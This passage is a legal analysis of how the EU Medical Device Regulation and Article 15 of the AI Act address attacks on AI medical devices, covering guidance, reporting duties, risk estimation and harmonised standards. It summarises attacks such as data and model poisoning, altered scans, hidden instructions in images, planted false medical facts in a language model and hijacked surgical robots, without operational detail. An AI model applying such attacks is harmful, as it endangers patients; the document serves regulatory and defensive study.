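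The MDR defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, whatever the cause. Poor security can cause harm. For example, someone could exploit weak access control to change how an implanted heart device works. So when MDR Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks, this includes security risks that affect safety, even in sections that don't mention security. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists such sections, including the basic requirement in section 1 that devices be safe and effective.

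The same reasoning applies to security measures that are too strict. In an emergency, doctors need immediate access to a heart implant, and a forgotten password could kill the patient. Blanking an idle screen protects personal data, but it is dangerous if the screen shows vital signs during an operation. The group therefore asks manufacturers to check every security measure for its effect on safety, and every safety measure for its effect on security.

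The group also broadens the meaning of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It generally assumes that attackers might in time find and use any exploitable vulnerability, so the manufacturer should plan for that. Plugging in an unsecured memory stick can count as foreseeable misuse, while loading X-rays from a CD may be intended use. Under this reading, loading an image from an outside clinic's disc may be intended use even if the image contains a hidden instruction. The manufacturer would still have to estimate the risk, because section 3 covers both intended use and misuse.

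The practical advice is that manufacturers should examine the device as an attacker would, list the ways in, and then test it, for instance by feeding it malformed data, scanning for known vulnerabilities and having an authorised expert try to break in. The device should also protect itself as far as possible and not depend on the hospital's firewall to make up for its flaws. This last point partly addresses the concern about section 17.4.

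Little of the advice concerns learned models. The document lists 18 security capabilities for a device, from automatic log-off to physical locks, but none specifically addresses training data or altered inputs. The suggested tests don't measure robust accuracy. The list is a decent checklist for securing the computer around the model, but manufacturers of AI devices have to work out largely on their own how to protect the model itself.

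### The objection that guidance is too weak

According to a notice on the document's first page, its views are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think it is "not adequate" to leave the link between safety and security to a document that nobody has to follow. They also doubt that the MDR does enough to prevent attacks, and suspect that some manufacturers would prefer to let accidents happen and settle the matter in court.

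They are less critical of the guidance's content. They think it works well for interpreting the MDR and removes any doubt that an injured patient can base a lawsuit on an attack.

The objection holds only for some requirements. Sections 17.2 and 18.8 bind manufacturers even without the guidance, so a robot with no access control would still break the law. The guidance matters where the law's terms are open to interpretation, such as "fault", "hazard" and "misuse". A manufacturer could defend a narrower reading of those terms, and a court could agree.

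A defender of the MDR could argue that lawyers overrate the difference between binding and non-binding texts. For most devices, a notified body examines the manufacturer's work before the device is sold. The technical documentation has to show how the device meets each relevant requirement, and the coordination group expects this to include the methods and results of security tests. A manufacturer that ignored the guidance would have to convince the notified body in some other way, which is probably more work than following it. Standards can also cover new kinds of attack without an amendment to the law.

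This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. BSI, which writes standards and runs a notified body, tells manufacturers that MDR Annex I contains cybersecurity requirements. That shows BSI is aware of the requirements, but it is little evidence of how strictly anyone checks them. The coordination group lists more than a dozen relevant standards, including ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62443-4-1 on secure product development. It warns that being listed doesn't give a standard the legal status of a harmonised one.

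The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also provides some evidence against the reply. It summarises an official evaluation of the medical device laws, which found that national authorities and notified bodies apply the requirements in ways that are "not sufficiently aligned". That finding covers all requirements, not just security. But if notified bodies differ on clinical evidence, which is their core business, they probably differ at least as much on penetration tests. Manufacturers can choose their notified body, so the least demanding body's standard matters more than the average standard.

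### Attacks that injure nobody

The coordination group's examples of incidents show the limit of the safety approach. In one, an intruder guesses the weak password of an anaesthesia machine and changes its settings, so the patient gets the wrong concentration. The group classes this as a serious incident. In another, an intruder guesses the weak password of a warming device for premature babies and copies the therapy and patient data. This is not a serious incident, because no baby is harmed.

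Both manufacturers made the same mistake, and the second intruder could perhaps have changed the temperature instead. Yet only the first manufacturer has to report under Article 87. Authorities learn from these reports that a type of device has a weak password, so they may not hear about the warming device until someone uses the flaw to hurt a patient.

Some of the other examples are hard to reconcile. The group doesn't class an incident as serious when a virus crashes an MRI scanner and patients have to go elsewhere, but it does when an attack makes an X-ray machine unavailable and delays diagnosis. It also calls an incident serious when an attacker obtains an X-ray machine's network communications, though it lists no safety harm. The table is only meant as an illustration, but if the group's experts couldn't apply the test consistently, manufacturers will struggle too.

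Other laws cover part of the gap. Data protection law applies to stolen patient records. Biasin and Kamenjašević note that the revised network security directive (NIS 2), still a proposal when they wrote, would require manufacturers to report the theft from the warming device. The timetable would differ from the Medical Device Regulation's, with a first notice due within 24 hours, and the report might go to a different authority. An attack that disrupts a hospital and endangers patients could require two reports. They fear that such overlaps will lead to fragmented rules and uneven protection.

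Model theft is harder to classify. When a competitor builds a copy of a diagnostic system from its answers, the original does not malfunction or lose performance, so it is doubtful that the theft counts as an incident under the MDR, let alone a serious one. The model may not contain personal data either. If an attacker then uses the copy to prepare altered scans, the manufacturer has missed the best moment to act by the time those scans reach a patient.

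The text of the MDR arguably goes further than treating attacks as a safety matter. Section 17.2 refers to information security without limiting it to attacks that injure someone. The coordination group quotes a definition from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that covers the "theft, deletion or alteration" of data. The group also tells manufacturers to consider security risks unrelated to safety, although it notes that confidentiality may fall under other laws. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja add that Article 97 lets authorities act against a device that breaks the rules without endangering anyone's health, which could include devices open to data theft. The gap in covering attacks that injure no one is therefore narrower for design than for reporting.

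### Risk when the attacker chooses the moment

The MDR defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition suits mechanical parts such as gears, whose failures an engineer can estimate in advance. When someone causes a failure on purpose, estimates of both probability and severity become unreliable.

Severity is the simpler problem. Suppose that for 2% of an operation, a surgical instrument is so close to an artery that a sudden jump would cause serious injury. A random fault that makes the arm jump will then cause serious injury about one time in 50. The malicious software that Alemzadeh's team tested on the RAVEN II waited for a critical moment, and an attacker who does this well could cause serious injury nearly every time. A manufacturer that treated all jumps as one hazard and used the figure for random faults would underestimate the harm from an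 attack by a factor of up to 50.

The probability of an attack is hard to estimate, because a vulnerability that nobody has used yet has no record of attacks, and attacks can begin the day someone publishes instructions. Attacks can also hit many devices together. If each of 500 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a certain mechanical fault each year, the manufacturer should expect one failure every two years, almost always on its own. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker disables all 500 at once, the expected number of failures is the same. A hospital can cope with one broken robot, but losing 500 at once is far more serious, and multiplying probability by severity for each device hides that difference.

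The coordination group points out that the number of safety hazards stays fairly stable over time, whereas the security of software can change quickly. It suggests using scoring systems instead of asking manufacturers to predict attacks. These systems rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw, and may weigh the attacker's gain against the effort. It also helps to assume that exploitable flaws will be exploited, because the manufacturer then does not need to guess when.

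This assumption is less useful for learned models. Nearly every image classifier has an exploitable flaw, because it misclassifies some carefully altered images. The manufacturer can't remove this flaw with a patch, so it has to decide how much resistance to such images is enough.

The MDR may even favour the model that is less robust to attacks. Under section 2 of MDR Annex I, manufacturers must reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. In the earlier example, retraining a classifier to resist attacks caused 50 more errors per thousand patients in normal use. A manufacturer that believes attacks are rare can argue that retraining would harm more patients than it protects. For a general screening programme, that may well be correct, but the argument depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows.

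### What "state of the art" demands

The MDR doesn't define the "state of the art" that section 17.2 requires. The coordination group expects manufacturers to justify their choices using standards, guidance, their own knowledge and published scientific information.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja take the phrase to mean regular updates and maintenance, along with security, verification and validation that together should catch all their categories of attack. In their reading, a manufacturer need not do what its industry doesn't know about or wouldn't expect, so it doesn't have to defend against nation states, which they call "impossible to include because of their immense power".

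The conclusion goes too far, because the state of the art is a standard for the manufacturer's methods and doesn't depend on who the attacker is. An intelligence service may well get in through an old vulnerability that has had a patch for months. The manufacturer should have installed that patch whoever might exploit the flaw. It can't reasonably prevent an attack that uses secret techniques or enormous resources, and a criminal gang could mount one too.

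Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja are stricter on liability. If a patient sues in Denmark, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the robot went on sale. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja would accept this defence only for extraordinary attacks, such as future ones that use quantum computers. In their view, an attack through a previously unknown flaw is foreseeable, since there is always some chance of one. They expect the two standards to overlap in practice. If so, manufacturers can't just wait for flaws to become known, but need designs in which a single unknown flaw doesn't give an attacker control of the arm. The coordination group also recommends this when it asks for several layers of defence.

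Published research has shown since at least 2018 that small changes to an input can make medical classifiers fail, so a manufacturer can hardly call such attacks unforeseeable. But in the current state of the art, no defence works reliably without reducing accuracy. A reasonable reading is that the manufacturer must know the published attacks, test for them, reduce the risk where it can and tell users about the risk that remains. Section 23.4(g) already requires the instructions for use to list any residual risks.

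That reading still leaves the manufacturer a lot of freedom, because the MDR doesn't specify which attack to test against, how much the attack may change the input, or what result counts as a pass. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so one firm could test with a weak attack and another with a strong one, and both could claim to follow the state of the art.

### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

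On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, mainly to cut costs, and it expects savings of more than €3 billion a year. Cybersecurity is a small part of the proposal, but its cybersecurity provisions address two of the weaknesses described above.

The first change would add an explicit mention of cybersecurity to the general safety and performance requirements in MDR Annex I. *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes this as a duty to minimise risks to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data, including risks from software updates and network connections. Confidentiality is the important addition because it would bring data theft clearly within the design requirements. The description does not mention attacks on models.

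The second change is a new Article 87a on reporting. The European Commission explains that the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report attacks but exempts medical devices. The MDR covers only incidents that endanger health, so neither law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report other security incidents. The Commission calls this "an important cybersecurity gap".

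Under Article 87a, manufacturers would have to report any device vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the device's security. The definitions come from the Cyber Resilience Act. Reports would go through Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, to ENISA and to the national teams that respond to computer security incidents. The theft from the warming device appears to be the kind of case the Commission has in mind.

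The deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. That seems slow for a vulnerability that attackers are already using, especially next to the 24 hours in the NIS 2 proposal. The Commission also wants to extend the normal deadline for serious incidents from 15 days to 30, though not for deaths, serious deterioration or public health threats. Article 87a wouldn't cover a flaw that a researcher finds before any attacker does. It also depends on the manufacturer noticing the attack, which is the main difficulty with altered scans.

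Other parts of the proposal would reduce outside checks. For many medium-risk devices, the notified body would examine the technical documentation of only one representative device from a group. Some software would move to a lower risk class. Notified bodies could carry out audits every two years where there are no safety issues, and would need a specific cause for unannounced audits. Each change may be a sensible way to save money, but together they weaken the argument that notified bodies make up for the MDR's brief wording on security, because the law would require more on paper with less outside checking. The proposal would also move the MDR to Section B of AI Act Annex I, which would change how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

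The proposal had not become law by the summer of 2026. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) submitted comments on the Commission's text on 9 July 2026. The proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, 2025). The new duties would take effect only once both had agreed on them, and either could still change the reporting deadline or the wording on cybersecurity.

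## Article 15 of the AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, from draft to law

Article 15, the part of the AI Act that deals with attackers, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI that treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness and safety". A Commission white paper of 2020 still put attacks under robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace this history and find that the 2021 draft was the first official document to move attacks from robustness to cybersecurity. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept that arrangement and expanded the text. In 2026 they postponed Article 15 through the Digital Omnibus on AI without changing its wording.

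### The draft and the final text

| Subject | 2021 draft | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | 15(1): an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "in the light of their intended purpose", and consistent performance over the life cycle | 15(1): the same, without the reference to purpose |
| Measurement | Nothing | 15(2): the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods |
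| Accuracy figures | 15(2): the provider states them in the instructions for use | 15(3): the same |
| Errors and faults | 15(3): systems must be "resilient" | 15(4): systems must be "as resilient as possible", through technical and organisational measures |
| Feedback loops | 15(3): the provider must mitigate biased outputs | 15(4): the provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk of them as far as possible |
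| Outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities | 15(4): systems must resist attempts to alter their "use or performance" | 15(5): "use, outputs or performance" |
| Attacks specific to AI | 15(4): measures to prevent and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws | 15(5): measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these, plus model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks |

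The missing reference to purpose in 15(1) makes little difference, because Article 8(1) of the final Act requires providers to take the intended purpose into account for every high-risk requirement, along with the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

### Accuracy figures and benchmarks

Article 15(3) requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't prescribe a metric. Nolte and colleagues interpret accuracy here as a goal that the provider can measure in several ways, and they warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another.

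Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. A model finds 18 of the tumours and raises 30 false alarms, so it gets 968 scans right, an accuracy of 96.8%. An attacker then alters the 20 tumour scans so that the model misses every tumour. The model still gets 950 scans right, so its accuracy falls only to 95%, but the share of tumours it finds falls from 90% to zero. A provider that reported only the change in accuracy could call this model robust.

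Besides accuracy figures, Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The 2021 draft already contained a similar provision. Section 23.4(ab) of the MDR requires the manufacturer to tell the hospital what IT security the software needs around it, but not how well the software itself performed in testing.

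The new Article 15(2) could in time make such figures comparable, but it is weak. It only requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and only "as appropriate". It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, the heading under which the Act covers deliberate attacks. A benchmark for altered scans would therefore have to fall under the catch-all phrase about other relevant performance metrics.

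### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Article 15(4) concerns unintentional failures. One example in Nolte and colleagues' paper is a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images differ slightly from those the model was trained on, so its readings may get worse. The organisational measures added in the final text could include a rule to recheck the model after every such upgrade.

Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy works well for faults that strike one component at a time, but it is less useful against an attacker, because a second copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the first. For most of the models in Clusmann's experiment, having a second copy check the first one's answers didn't help.

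The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after the sale. For example, if a model overlooks small tumours, the hospital may record those patients as healthy. If the model then learns from those records, it will overlook more small tumours. Nolte and colleagues note that feedback loops can also affect a model that has stopped learning, because its outputs may change which patients the hospital scans next. They think the provider may have to deal with this under the general duty in Article 15(1).

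When a system keeps learning after it is sold, attackers also have more time to poison its data. Its learning can therefore fall under Article 15(4) when bad records get in by accident and under Article 15(5) when an attacker plants them.

### Attacks by outsiders

Article 15(5) first sets a general duty for high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability. This covers ordinary break-ins as well as attacks on the model. The RAVEN II surgical robot, for example, accepted commands from any computer on the network. If a surgical robot with AI did the same, a hijacker would be altering its use through a vulnerability, even if the attack did not involve the AI.

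The word "outputs", which the 2021 draft lacked, is useful because an attacker may change a few answers without affecting the system's general performance. The language model with planted false medical facts, for example, did about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A provider working from the draft could have argued that the model's performance hadn't changed.

The paragraph then turns to vulnerabilities specific to AI and names the attacks that a provider must address "where appropriate":

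- Data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.
- Model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts "pre-trained components used in training". This is new in the final text. Developers of medical image models have often started from the same few pretrained networks, so one corrupted component could end up in many devices.
- Adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The altered X-rays of the 2018 experiments are a clear case.
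- Confidentiality attacks, also new, in which the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model.
- Model flaws, which are not an attack at all and have puzzled commentators.

Prompt injection is not named in the list. It probably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake, and Nolte and colleagues consider the list non-exhaustive in any case.

The draft required providers to "prevent and control" such attacks. The final text adds that they must detect, respond to and resolve them. This is more realistic for learned models, since no known training method protects a model against every harmful change to an image. The detector that Alemzadeh's team built for the RAVEN II and the filter that Alber's team built for language models are measures of this kind, since they leave the vulnerability in place and try to catch its effects.

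It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a dishonest doctor who alters images to obtain an insurer's approval. The doctor has permission to submit images and so is hardly an unauthorised third party. But the words "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" are not limited to inputs from unauthorised third parties. They could cover altered images from anybody, or merely illustrate the general duty, which is limited to unauthorised third parties. The broader reading seems better policy because passwords do not stop insiders, but the text supports both.

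### Human oversight as a safeguard

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cited Article 14 together with Article 15, and Article 14(4) connects the two. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A surgeon who sees a robotic arm move strangely can therefore stop it whatever the cause, although the paragraph doesn't mention attackers.

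How much this helps depends on the attack. Bonaci's volunteers had time to adjust when the team inverted the robot's arms, but the jumps in Alemzadeh's experiments were over before anyone could have reached a button. An altered scan may look normal to the overseer.

Attackers can target the stop button, as they did in Bonaci's experiments. The final text requires a stop that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", words the draft lacked. A safe halt reduces the danger of a malicious stop, but it doesn't help a patient whose operation can't continue, so Article 15 also requires the provider to secure the stop function.

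### Protecting the system as well as the patient

Under the MDR, a manufacturer considers what could injure a patient, which may include an attack. Article 15(5), which doesn't mention patients, covers any attack that changes how someone uses the system, what the system produces or how well it works.

An intruder could alter old scans in a hospital's archive so that an AI system reports illnesses the patients never had, and a dishonest clinic could bill for treating them. If nobody receives the treatment, nobody is injured, and the MDR's risk management hardly applies. Article 15(5) of the AI Act still applies because the system's outputs have changed. The AI Act also lists confidentiality attacks, so it covers the copying of a diagnostic model, which the MDR's incident rules probably don't cover.

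By naming the attacks, Article 15 also affects what a company has to justify. No attack on a learned model in clinical use has come to light, so a manufacturer can argue under the MDR that the risk is small and offer no further justification. Under the AI Act, the technical documentation has to show compliance with Article 15, so a provider that takes no measures against data poisoning should be ready to explain why none was appropriate.

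Harm to people still matters, because the security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The Act defines risk much as the MDR does, by the probability and severity of harm, and Nolte and colleagues note that it is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A theft that causes only financial loss to the provider may therefore call for little protection, even though the Act lists such attacks. Providers must also estimate how likely an attack is, which is as hard under the Act as under the MDR.

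Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus on AI lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI systems, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, and lack of transparency. According to the recital, the AI Act complements product laws such as the MDR without duplicating them. This slightly understates the overlap, since an attack that injures a patient falls under both laws. The recital is not binding, but it makes it harder to argue that a good MDR file automatically covers attacks on the model.

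The same amendment requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that certain requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited. The MDR's brief provisions on information security look like a poor substitute for the list of attacks in Article 15(5).

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues object to the way the AI Act assigns accidents to robustness and deliberate attacks to cybersecurity, because EU law already defined cybersecurity to include both. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers any event that could damage network and information systems, deliberate or not. The AI Act itself relies on that law in Article 42(2), which treats a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate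 covers them.

Recital 27 of the AI Act adds to the confusion by describing "technical robustness" as including resistance to attempts to alter a system's use. Nolte and colleagues think this description is left over from the 2019 guidelines.

The problem with certificates is untidy but probably does little harm, since a certificate helps only with what it covers. Dividing failures by intention could cause more trouble. For example, the robot's image recognition may fail when the light in the operating theatre changes. That failure falls under Article 15(4) if a cleaner dimmed the lamp, but under Article 15(5) if a hacker did. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, and an investigator may never learn who dimmed the lamp.

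A company could easily leave this case untested if its robustness team tries ordinary variations in lighting and its security team examines the network. Neither team searches for the exact lighting that most degrades the model's output, although an attacker would. The standards bodies have divided the work in the same way. Working group 4 of the joint European committee on AI is responsible for robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Working group 5 is responsible for the cybersecurity standard, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

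### Undefined terms

Article 15 applies to AI systems, whereas most research on attacks tests models. A system also has sensors, databases, network connections and a user interface. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. For a surgical robot, this would mean testing the image recognition, the link to the console and the control software. Combining the results is harder because an attacker can combine two weaknesses that each look minor, such as a poorly protected camera connection and a model that accepts every frame. Good scores for the components therefore don't guarantee a secure robot.

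The Act also doesn't define "vulnerability" or explain which vulnerabilities are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with software that follows rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. Some of the attacks on medical devices are easy to classify this way. Hidden instructions in a scan exploit a weakness specific to AI, because they wouldn't work on rule-based software. A robot that accepts commands from strangers has an ordinary weakness, since it would still accept them if it ran on rule-based software. The hacked lamp is harder to classify, because hand-written image recognition can also fail in bad light.

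"Model flaws" is the vaguest item in the list of attacks. In ordinary software a flaw is a programmer's mistake, but the other attacks on the list exploit the normal properties of a model that works as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading is nearly circular, but it does keep ordinary inaccuracy out of the cybersecurity clause.

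Providers also have to guess what it means to perform "consistently" throughout the "lifecycle". Researchers often measure consistency by variance, which is how much a score varies around its average. By that measure, a model that withstands 70% of attacks every month is more consistent than one that varies between 75% and 95%, although the second is always more secure. Consistency alone is therefore not enough, and Article 15(1) also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

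Even a model that never changes can still become less secure, because researchers publish better attacks. If "consistently" applies to resistance against current attacks, the provider has to keep testing and updating the system for as long as hospitals use it.

Article 15(4) requires technical and organisational measures for robustness, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, which looks like an oversight. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds of measures for security. Some of the best protection against data poisoning is organisational, such as limiting who may change the training data and having a second person approve each change. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15 requires providers to take such steps. They note that Article 26 requires deployers to take organisational measures, but a hospital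 that deploys a system can't control who had access to the training data years earlier.

### How much resistance is enough

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, while 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" against attackers, with solutions "appropriate" to the risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is somewhat stricter than the cybersecurity duty. They suggest this may be because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what outsiders do.

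The drafting history suggests another explanation. The 2021 draft required systems to be "resilient" against errors as well, with no qualifier. No provider could guarantee that if it were read literally, so the legislators may have added "as possible" to soften the duty. If so, the wording gives little support for a stricter standard on robustness. The practical difference may be small anyway, because Article 9 lets providers balance the requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk in both areas.

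That balancing affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A provider can still argue, as under the MDR, that more resistance to attacks would mean more wrong diagnoses in ordinary use. But each of the three properties must reach an appropriate level, so a provider can't give up that resistance entirely to improve accuracy. Nolte and colleagues also point out that researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

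A provider can learn from Article 15 which attacks to consider, but not how strong a test to use or what score is good enough.

### Standards for each use, or open wording

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single number could work for all systems. A claim of robustness is incomplete until the provider specifies what should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

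Suitable robustness metrics also differ between medical devices. For a model that screens for cancer, the share of tumours found should stay stable when the hospital changes the scanner, the radiation dose or the imaging protocol. For a model that guides a surgical instrument, the error in millimetres and the response time matter more. A general standard that required both providers to "test robustness with suitable metrics" would not help them choose those metrics.

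Tamponi and colleagues make this complaint about ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report that the European bodies have adopted. The report covers only neural networks and gives an overview of methods for assessing them. Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered approach instead. General standards would define shared principles and terms, and standards for each domain would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would collect methods and benchmarks, and providers could suggest additions.

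The proposal fits the evidence on medical attacks well, since the likely attacker and the available route of attack differ widely between devices. But it would require many more standards from organisations that are already late with the general ones. Somebody would also have to vet the repository, because providers have an interest in suggesting tests that their own products pass.

There is a good case for keeping the wording of the law itself general. Nolte and colleagues observe that nobody can anticipate every attack and that attackers adapt to each defence. The 2021 version of the list in Article 15 lacked model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and the 2024 version doesn't name prompt injection. General words such as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" can cover a new technique without an amendment. A fixed test in the law would also encourage companies to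 build models that pass it but are still easy to fool, like the defences that analysts broke in 2018.

Open wording works best for providers that want to do well. The Commission's impact assessment for the draft acknowledged that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", and justified the requirements as a way to make substandard operators improve. Those operators are the most likely to test against a weak attack, report a good score and call it appropriate. An open law with specific standards beneath it is probably the best arrangement, but only if somebody finishes the standards.

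### The harmonised standards so far

The European Commission's *General FAQ* shows that the Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After missing the deadlines of April and August 2025, the standards bodies changed their procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut that skips the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leaves comments for the next version. This saves time, but if an expert points out during the enquiry that a security test is too weak, the test may be published before that comment is addressed.

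EN 18286, on quality management, is the only finished standard. The standards bodies had published it by July 2026, when the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed it. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it in the Official Journal, as it explains in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. It announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

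EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have documented procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody tests for attacks, but they don't determine which attacks the tester tries or what result counts as a pass. A provider can't use this standard to show that a particular model meets Article 15.

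Work on robustness has partly restarted. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute, took comments until 6 January 2026 on a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. By July, that number belonged to a draft on transparency. A separate project on robustness, Part 5, began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same starting date for Part 4, on accuracy. DIN's project pages list no draft text for either part.

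The available descriptions suggest that these standards will be general. ISS described the combined draft as "high-level horizontal requirements". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. If Part 5 is equally general, the manufacturer of a cancer-screening model will still have to choose its own tests, as Tamponi and colleagues warned.

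The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has got further. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Its abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word, from data poisoning to the unexplained "model flaws". The abstract adds that the draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, which would fill the gap in Article 15(5), and that it offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal.

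Those criteria could be the most important part of the standard. If they set the strength of the test attack, different manufacturers' results become comparable, but they add little to the law if they only require the manufacturer to consider the attack and record a decision.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Tamponi and colleagues write that copyright keeps even finished standards from researchers who don't pay for them.

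### What a provider can rely on now

Article 15 applies to providers of AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027. These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI only call on the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time".

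Until the Official Journal cites standards on robustness and cybersecurity, a provider must show by its own means that its system complies with Article 15. Where it hasn't applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted and to list any other standards it used. The draft cybersecurity standard is already on sale and is a sensible starting point, since it shows what the experts currently expect. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for testing neural networks. Neither gives a presumption of conformity. For a medical device, a provider could add the penetration tests that the MDR guidance recommends and a record of which attacks it tried on the model, how strong they were and why it considers the result acceptable.

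A certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act counts towards Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only where it covers them, and a certificate for general IT security probably covers little about altered scans. The 2026 amendment also lets some products rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, but that law exempts medical devices.

The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on combining the Act's requirements with those of product laws such as the MDR. The 2026 amendment also obliges it to request standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules. These standards would suit medical devices better than a general standard, but they are to build on harmonised standards that mostly don't exist yet.

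Some providers won't have to comply with Article 15 for years. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date in Article 111(2), it may keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A provider that discovers a serious weakness in an older model may therefore hesitate to redesign it, because a thorough repair could make all of Article 15 apply to that device.

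## What staff, notified bodies and authorities must know

Neither regulation specifies how much resistance to attack is enough, so people have to judge each device. The manufacturer judges first, a notified body can disagree before the device is sold, and a competent authority can step in afterwards. Hospital staff matter too, because they are usually the only people present when an attack takes effect. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja assume that manufacturers, doctors, hospitals, lawyers and policymakers all have trouble keeping up with systems like surgical robots.

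The AI Act requires more knowledge from hospital staff and national authorities than the MDR does, but the MDR sets considerably stricter knowledge requirements for notified bodies.

### The people who oversee the system

The 2021 draft made human oversight mainly the provider's job. Article 14 required the provider to design a high-risk system so that its overseers could "fully understand" what it can and can't do, and could notice when it behaved oddly. Article 29 listed the duties of users such as hospitals but did not require them to choose competent overseers. Only a non-binding recital mentioned the overseers' competence, training and authority.

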